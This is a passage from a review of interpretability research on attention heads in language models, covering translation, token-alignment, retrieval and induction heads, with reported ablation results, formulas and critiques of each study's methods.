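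Lasnier and colleagues compared their heads with three earlier sets. One came from *Exploring Translation Mechanism of Large Language Models* (2025), a study of single-word translation. It distinguishes heads that attend to source-language tokens from heads that track indications of translation in the prompt. Four of the study's top five heads for English to Chinese in Llama-2-7b turned out to be language heads, which is unsurprising because the study's corrupted prompts changed the instruction or left out the target language. But the study's most important head had almost no effect in the new test.

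The second set came from 2024 work by Wang and colleagues on wrong-language and repetition errors. Three of their top five heads in Llama-2-7b were also among the new top five translation heads for English to Chinese. The third set, heads that track individual words, had no overlap with either new group.

### Heads that follow the words

Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Token Alignment Heads*, studied heads that link each word of a translation to its source. To score a head, they need to know which source token corresponds to each token of the translation. The score is the share of these tokens for which the head attends most to the right source token:

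$$\text{TranslationScore}(h) = \frac{\text{aligned tokens where } h \text{ attends most to the matching source token}}{\text{all aligned tokens}}$$

When a model translates "naval blockade" as "blocus naval", a good alignment head attends first to "blockade" and then back to "naval". Olsson and colleagues saw the same behavior in their translation head, but researchers can now score every head for it.

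Liu and colleagues found such heads in every model they studied. They make up a small fraction of all heads and are largely the same across language pairs. Removing them sharply reduced translation quality, while removing random other heads had little effect. Removing the translation heads also hurt performance on other multilingual tasks to varying degrees. During training, the number of these heads rose quickly, then stabilized, and later fell.

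It makes sense that none of these heads appeared in the search by Lasnier and colleagues. If a head fetches "blockade" for one sentence and "mosquito" for another, its output should mostly average out across sentences. Both corrupted prompts also leave the final sentence intact, so a head that reads that sentence has little to restore.

The alignment score measures only where a head attends, not what it writes, so a head that tracks the model's place in the source could score well without carrying any meaning. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) reports that some heads in EuroLLM 1.7B Instruct attended strongly to the words needed to translate an ambiguous phrase, but reducing that attention did not make the model significantly less accurate. Other heads attending to the same words may have compensated. Liu and colleagues'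 ablations show that their heads matter as a group, but not whether the heads supply a word's meaning or only its position. Patching the heads' outputs from one sentence into another, as Feucht and colleagues did with concept heads and single words, would help settle this.

Knowing only where alignment heads attend is already useful in simultaneous translation, which has to begin before the speaker has finished. *AlignAtt4LLM* (Fuxa and Macháček, 2026) uses these heads to decide how much of a translation is safe to release. Gemma-4 E4B drafts a few tokens, and the system checks which source word the heads attend to for each one. If that word lies too far beyond the speech received so far, the system drops the rest of the draft.

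They chose the best 8 of the model's 336 heads for each language pair. For German, Chinese and Italian, these heads together picked the right source token 90% to 93% of the time, compared with 66% to 68% for all 336. At low delay, the system scored higher than the competition's baseline from English into German (28.8 BLEU against 22.4) and Italian (40.1 against 30.6), but lower into Chinese (36.0 against 40.9).

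The choice of heads mattered less for translation than for alignment. In a separate German test, using all 336 heads gave slightly better translations but added about 0.1 seconds of delay, or 0.18 seconds when Fuxa and Macháček counted computing time. The system only reads the heads' attention, so its success does not show that the model translates through these heads.

### Heads that retrieve a fact in another language

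In *Identifying Crucial Attention Heads for Multilingual Language Models*, Patel, Trivedi and colleagues (2026) used a similar score on a different task. They hid a sentence in a long text, asked a question about it, and had the model answer in another language. In most tests, the text was in English and the answer was in a language such as German or Swahili. Retrieval-transition heads are those that attend most to the source token matching the one in the answer. Ordinary retrieval heads do the same when the question, text and answer share a language, so they can copy the fact literally.

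In Qwen2.5-7B, the top 15 retrieval heads and the top 15 retrieval-transition heads had two heads in common for each of English, German and Swahili, six for Chinese and none for Afrikaans. About half of the top 50 were the same. The leading retrieval-transition heads were mostly in the middle layers, while many of the leading retrieval heads were in the last few. This resembles the 2025 finding that the heads that copy whole words are in earlier layers than many of those that copy tokens, although Patel and colleagues did not compare their heads with either group.

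They then disabled 25 heads of each kind and tested the models on tasks where the question and answer were in the same language. The table gives average accuracy, in per cent, on math word problems in English, Chinese, German and Swahili.

| Model | Intact | 25 random heads disabled | 25 retrieval heads disabled | 25 retrieval-transition heads disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct | 60.7 | 52.0 | 38.9 | 6.7 |
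| Qwen2.5-7B Instruct | 24.7 | 23.3 | 19.7 | 7.7 |

Patel and colleagues conclude that these heads turn a model's internal concepts, which are not tied to the output language, into words of that language. But in English alone, Llama's accuracy fell from 73.2% to 3.6% without them, so they must matter even when no translation is involved. They could be converting concepts to words there too, or doing something more basic. On another benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B often became incoherent or repetitive without them. Removing random heads from the same middle layers would help show how much of the damage is specific to these heads.

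The search hid one of three sentences at many depths in texts of different lengths, so a head's score may depend on those sentences. The search also relied on a language model to match source and answer tokens, and about a third of its matches were wrong in a check against human judgments on English and Chinese.

### The same heads for 56 language pairs

In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model needs separate mechanisms for each language pair. They hypothesized that it converts a sentence into features shared between languages and tasks, then generates the translation from those features.

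If so, translation quality should depend on how well a model handles each language, not on the particular pair. Brinton and colleagues predicted BLEU scores from a model's accuracy $l$ on general-knowledge questions in the source language $S$ and the target language $T$:

$$\text{BLEU}_{ST} \approx \beta_S\, l_S + \beta_T\, l_T + \beta_0$$

This explained 74% of the variance for Llama-3.1-8B and 51% for Aya-23-8B, across 18 languages. Adding the product $l_S \cdot l_T$ improved the prediction by less than one percentage point. However, a product of two accuracies cannot reflect how closely related the languages are, so it would probably miss a shortcut between Spanish and Portuguese. A better test used each language's average BLEU as source and as target. It explained 93% of the variance for Llama and 88% for Aya, leaving little that could be specific to a language pair.

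Further training gave similar evidence. Llama's BLEU score for translating Xhosa into English rose from 16.8 to 24.8 after training on ordinary text, mostly in Xhosa, and to 24.9 after training on paired Xhosa and English sentences. For a smaller Aya model, ordinary text produced 73% as much gain as paired sentences did.

To find the heads involved, Brinton and colleagues kept a correct translation fixed and changed the sentence the model had to translate. They estimated how much each head's output at the last prompt token contributed to the model's preference for that translation when the prompt contained the matching sentence. Unlike Lasnier and colleagues' method, this one is designed to find heads whose output depends on the particular sentence.

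They compared the effects with three controls. In the first, neither source sentence matched the translation. In the second, the model had to copy a sentence in the same language. The third combined both changes. For each model, the table averages the published effects of the ten heads with the largest translation-specific effect.

| Condition | Llama-3.1-8B | Aya-23-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct translation | 0.67 | 0.40 |
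| Unrelated sentence in the other language | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| Copying in the same language | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Unrelated sentence in the same language | 0.03 | 0.02 |

Brinton and colleagues ranked the heads by the difference between the first two rows, so that gap is partly a result of the ranking. They did not use the copying results in the ranking, so the small effect on copying is more informative. It fits the idea that exact copying has another route, but it doesn't show that these heads are useless for copying, because other heads may compensate.

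The same heads mattered across all 56 ordered pairs of eight languages. Nine of Llama's top ten were among the 30 strongest heads for every pair, and the tenth was among them for all but one. Each head also nearly always pushed the same way, either toward the correct translation or against it. This is good evidence that the model reuses heads, but weaker evidence that it reuses features, because one head could handle French and Hebrew in different parts of its vector. The averaging experiment by Dumas and colleagues tests shared meaning more directly. When Brinton and colleagues looked at individual features instead of heads, the translation features stood out less clearly from the controls.

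They also mean-ablated ten heads that favored the correct translation. BLEU fell in all eight target languages, by roughly twice as much as when they removed random heads from the same layers. The models also became worse at telling right from wrong answers on the general-knowledge questions, which suggests that the heads are used for more than translation. The grammar results don't support this, because removing the heads weakened the models' preference for grammatical sentences only about as much as removing random heads from the same layers did.

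The search covered only the last position before the translation begins. A head that looks up each source word as the model translates it acts mostly at later positions, so a token alignment head could score low even if it is essential to translating the rest of the sentence.

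## 2026: how a head chooses among imperfect matches in ordinary text

When a model translates a sentence, a head can usually attend to one counterpart of each word in the source. Ordinary text often has many possible matches. Within a few pages of a novel, "the" appears dozens of times before different nouns, and a head that compares only the current token can't distinguish between them. To help predict the next noun, the head must attend more to places that resemble the current one in other ways, which might include sharing more tokens with it, leading to similar continuations or concerning the same subject.

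### Contexts with similar continuations

Kim, Mantena and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head*, built an explicit fuzzy-matching mechanism instead of looking for one in an existing model, because they wanted a language model whose predictions people can trace. Their generalized induction head searches the input for earlier sequences similar to the latest one and predicts the next token from what followed them. It combines exact matching, which requires the last few tokens to be identical, with fuzzy matching by a small neural network.

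The network learns its idea of similarity from a larger language model. Two sequences count as similar if the larger model expects similar next tokens after both. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two predicted distributions and $M$ is their average, the Jensen–Shannon divergence measures how far apart they are:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \,\|\, M)$$

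It is zero when the predictions are identical and largest when they have no possible token in common.

The model predicted the next token up to 25 percentage points more accurately than other interpretable models, narrowing the gap between interpretable models and ordinary large language models. In a separate test on brain scans, it improved predictions of people's neural responses to language by 20%.

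This kind of similarity suits a head that copies literally, because it reflects whether an earlier continuation would fit again, but it differs from similarity of meaning. "She opened the" and "She closed the" mean opposite things, yet "door" or "window" could follow either. An English phrase and its French translation mean the same, but one should continue in English and the other in French, so the measure would treat them as very different. Unlike the 2022 translation head, a head that matched this way could not follow a sentence from one language into another. The gains of Kim and colleagues show that fuzzy matching helps prediction, but not that attention heads use the same measure.

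### Counting the tokens that match

In *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* (July 2026), D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues showed that even a two-layer induction circuit can match softly. They trained small models on Markov chains of order $k$, random sequences in which the next token depends only on the last $k$ tokens. Each sequence follows its own random rule, so the model has to infer from the sequence itself what tends to follow each context.

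In the first layer of the circuit, $k$ heads each copy the token a fixed number of places back, so every position holds a record of the $k$ tokens before it. A head in the second layer compares these records with the last $k$ tokens of the text, which ends at position $T$. It gives each earlier position $s$ the weight

$$w_s = \exp\Bigl(\sum_{r=1}^{k} \beta_r\, \mathbb{1}[x_{T-r+1} = x_{s-r}]\Bigr)$$

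The term in brackets is 1 if the two tokens are identical and 0 if they are not. The number $\beta_r$ sets how much a match on the $r$-th most recent token counts. The probability of a token $m$ is then roughly the share of the weight on positions that hold $m$:

$$P(m) = \frac{e^{\kappa}/|V| + \sum_{s:\,x_s = m} w_s}{e^{\kappa} + \sum_s w_s}$$

Here $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and $\kappa$ is the attention score of a special token at the start of the text. Without this token, both $e^{\kappa}$ terms disappear.

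In an invented example with $k = 2$, one earlier position matches both of the last two tokens, five match only one of them, and twenty match neither. The table shows how the head divides its attention when both tokens have the same $\beta$.

| Earlier places | Share of attention at β = 1 | Share of attention at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| One that matches both tokens | 18% | 97% |
| Five that match one token | 33% | 3% |
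| Twenty that match neither | 49% | 0.1% |

As $\beta$ grows, the head attends only to full matches, and its prediction becomes a tally of what followed this exact context before. This tally is unreliable for rare contexts and gives zero probability to any token that has not yet followed the context. With a smaller $\beta$, partial matches also contribute. If the text in the example had no full match, the five partial matches would receive 97% of the attention at $\beta = 5$.

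Older language models based on word counts handled rare contexts similarly, by mixing in counts for shorter contexts or falling back on them. The circuit does this through the softmax, with no extra rule. It also gives weight to broken matches, such as "to … the" with a different word in the middle, whereas the classical methods require an unbroken run of matching words.

The start token provides another safeguard, because attending to it adds the same small amount to every token's probability. With a suitable $\kappa$ and very sharp attention, the prediction becomes

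$$P(m) = \frac{N(m) + \alpha}{N + \alpha |V|}$$

where $N$ is the number of times the current context has occurred, $N(m)$ is the number of times $m$ followed it, and $\alpha$ is a constant. Suppose that the vocabulary has five tokens and that a context has occurred three times, followed twice by A and once by B. A plain tally gives A a probability of 2/3 and the three unseen tokens zero. With $\alpha = 1$, A gets 3/8 and each unseen token gets 1/8. Researchers often treat attention to a start token as a head's way of doing nothing, but in this circuit it makes the prediction more cautious.

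D'Angelo and colleagues tested the theory with $k = 2$ and five tokens. They compared a circuit with handwritten weights to trained models, including a standard two-layer transformer. In one dataset, each context had its own rule, unrelated to the others. Without a start token, the handwritten circuit with sharp attention predicted short sequences poorly. Softening its attention or adding a start token brought it close to the best possible predictor, and the trained models did about as well.

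In the other dataset, contexts that ended in the same token had related rules, which made partial matches informative. All the models did better on this dataset than any fixed $\alpha$ in the formula above. The handwritten circuit matched the fully trained models even though it had only two adjustable numbers, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$. The trained models attended to both full and partial matches, as predicted. The learned weights also favored a match on the most recent token, which makes sense because that token determined which rules were related.

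The circuit is flexible about how many tokens must match, but each comparison is all or nothing. It treats "couch" and "lamp" as equally different from "sofa", unlike a head that measures how similar words are. D'Angelo and colleagues explain why training on these sequences would produce only exact matching. The tokens are arbitrary labels, so swapping every A with every B gives an equally likely sequence. They prove that training preserves this symmetry if the model starts out symmetric, and the head can then only test whether two tokens are identical.

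Words are not interchangeable in this way. A model trained on real text can benefit from learning that "sofa" and "couch" are used similarly, and it could in principle run the same circuit with a graded comparison. The theory covers only two-layer models and artificial sequences.

### Choosing among several successors

In a larger model, induction heads differ in which matches they attend to. Saanum and Schulz (2025), in *Not all induction heads are created equal*, gave Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row and examined the induction heads in layer 15. One attended mostly to the latest repetition, one to the first, and one to all of them about equally. Another also spread its attention over the repetitions, but included the tokens around each successor.

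When they scrambled the third repetition, two of the heads almost stopped attending to it, although it still contained the same tokens. They also made three scrambled versions of the phrase and showed each three times in mixed order, so a token could be followed by a different token in each version. During the first three phrases, one head attended to all versions alike. After that, it attended mainly to earlier copies of the current version.

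Saanum and Schulz suggest that the head learns, perhaps from prediction errors. A simpler explanation is that it compares several preceding tokens, as D'Angelo and colleagues' circuit does. Such a head would also seem to learn, because at first there are few or no earlier copies of the right version.

A follow-up by Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025), *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*, found evidence for a mechanism of this kind. They arranged random tokens in several fixed orders, so that a model could infer which order applied only from the preceding tokens. In every model they tested, some induction heads learned to attend to the right successor. These adaptive heads were in later layers than the static ones, which did not learn. Removing all the induction heads reduced the two smaller Qwen2.5 models to chance performance, while removing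 the same number of other heads had little effect.

Saanum and colleagues also removed a single previous-token head from the layer just before an induction head. The induction head still attended mainly to successors of the current token, but it almost lost its preference for the right ones, so the removed head must have supplied information about the wider context. They suggest that such heads work as a chain. If each position already holds information about the position before it, looking one token back also brings in information from further away.

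Other experiments are consistent with a role for induction heads in this choice. In *Beyond Semantics* (2025), disabling the top 50 or 100 induction heads in Llama, Mistral, Qwen and Gemma models lowered the probability of the correct successor and shifted probability to successors from other parts of the prompt. *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026) reports that removing induction heads harms a model's ability to recall a list in order more than removing random heads does.

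None of the behavior described so far depends on what words mean. To test the heads on ordinary language, Saanum and colleagues wrote 16 English prompts and used each in two orders. In one prompt, a traveler sees the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco. The next sentence mentions the Alamo again and ends with "San". An adaptive head attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head attended to both about equally. The average over all the prompts showed the same difference.

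The repeated word "Alamo" could have guided that choice, but some of the other prompts have no such clue. In one, a person who likes both Stephen Hawking and Stephen King feels like reading fiction and picks up a book by "Stephen". To prefer "King", the model must use information about who wrote novels. But the head may not use this information. If earlier layers already predict "King", the head only needs to attend to a token that matches that prediction. Ablating the head on these prompts would show whether the model's choice depends on the head.

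### What heads choose while reading novels

Oskin's census of Mistral-7B measures how much attention goes to repeated tokens in ordinary prose, using 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60% of attention goes to default positions, or sinks. About half of the rest goes to the nearest 64 tokens.

Two of the census categories are forms of induction. Exact induction looks back to the last occurrence of the current token. The other form finds the earlier position by comparing the model's internal states in a middle layer instead of comparing tokens. Each category receives only 1.7% of the non-sink attention.

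Oskin then tested whether heads prefer positions where more of the preceding tokens match. The test used lift, which is a head's attention to a position divided by its average attention at the same distance. A lift of 1 means no preference.

| Tokens in the match | Lift |
|---|---|
| One | 1.71 |
| Two | 3.80 |
| Three or more | 4.6 |

Some heads show a much stronger preference for longer matches. In one layer-18 head, the lift rises from about 21 for a one-token match to 176 for a two-token match. Of the 107 heads with a lift of at least 3 for a one-token match, 101 attend at least 1.5 times as strongly to longer matches.

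Oskin considers this the same rule that D'Angelo and colleagues found, in which attention grows exponentially with overlap. The pooled figures fit that rule only loosely. If every token counted equally, each additional matching token would multiply attention by the same factor, but the second multiplies it by 2.2 and the third by only about 1.2. The theory allows older tokens to count less, so these figures don't contradict it. But longer matches are probably also more common in passages about the same subject, so a head that chose by subject could show a rising lift too.

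Better evidence that heads choose by content comes from 16 heads in the middle layers, which Oskin calls reader heads. They attend to an earlier occurrence of the current token, and the token that followed it there is a good guess at the model's own next prediction. Oskin selected the heads on one half of the novels and tested them on the other, then swapped the halves. Thirteen of the 16 were the same both times.

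Copying from the places these heads chose improved a word-count forecaster's agreement with the model by about 1.6 percentage points. Copying from the place with the longest unbroken match improved it by less than one point. Two more flexible rules, one based on classes of words and one on a learned similarity over the previous eight tokens, helped about as much as the longest-match rule.

The reader heads and the longest-match rule picked the same place about half the time. In about a tenth of cases, they picked different places and the heads were right. In about 80% of those cases, the place the heads chose shared no preceding token with the present one. For example, the heads completed "to pay the" from "to tell the [coach]", which appeared shortly before in the same scene.

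The 80% figure is less striking than it seems, because low overlap is to be expected in cases where the heads passed over the longest match. Oskin acknowledges that the census did not measure how common low overlap is among all earlier occurrences. Most earlier uses of "the", for example, probably share no preceding token with the current one.

The example is also ambiguous because both phrases have "to" two places before "the". The circuit of D'Angelo and colleagues would give weight to this broken match, but a rule based on unbroken runs would miss it. Even so, the heads added about 0.9 points to the best rule based on text alone. The learned similarity could have used clues like "to … the", so the heads probably also use other information, such as the scene or the person being discussed.

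Oskin removed no heads, so the census does not show that the model depends on these choices. The comparison also covers only earlier occurrences of the current token, so content serves only to choose among exact one-token matches. It would miss a head that matched "aunt" with "uncle", as some heads in Claude Haiku 3.5 do. The census would count most attention of that kind in a broad category for distant content words, which receives 18.4% of the non-sink attention.

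### Matching by description over long distances

To test what happens when no word is shared, Oskin hid a seven-digit code in a long text and linked it to a particular word. The question either used that word or referred to the same thing without sharing any content word with the passage, such as by asking about "the pet" when the passage mentions "the cat". Three other codes in the same format served as decoys. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Far" means 32,000 tokens back for Mistral-7B and 128,000 for the Llama models.

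| Model | Described, 1,000 tokens back | Described, 5,000 tokens back | Described, far | Named, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 95 | 63 | 7 | 89 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 89 | 44 | 9 | 94 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 99 | 84 | 0 | 94 |

The largest model still answered 75% of the described questions correctly at 20,000 tokens, but none at 128,000. Picking one of the four codes at random would score about 25%, so the models did worse than chance at long range. For Llama-3.1-8B, the filler text also changed between the near and far tests, so distance may not explain all of its decline. The other two models had the same kind of filler throughout.

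Oskin compares this failure to results on NoLiMa, a benchmark in which questions and answers share as few words as possible. In an example from *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025), a text mentions that Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden.

Distance alone probably does not cause the failure. In a test on Mistral-7B, Oskin changed the stored positions so that the passage appeared only about 8,000 tokens back. The model then answered 24 of 25 questions that named the item, but only one of 25 that described it. These tests measure the model's answers, not what particular heads do, so the heads might fail to find the described passage, or find it and fail to use it. The tests also cover only open models from 2023 and 2024, and newer models may have a longer range.

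Letting the model first write the name of the described thing helped much more. Mistral-7B's correct answers rose from 9 to 56 out of 81, and Llama-3.1-8B's from 13 to 61. When Oskin supplied the correct name, Llama-3.1-8B found the code in all 59 cases. These models can often work out which word a description refers to. Once the word is in the recent text, they can find the distant passage by matching that word exactly.
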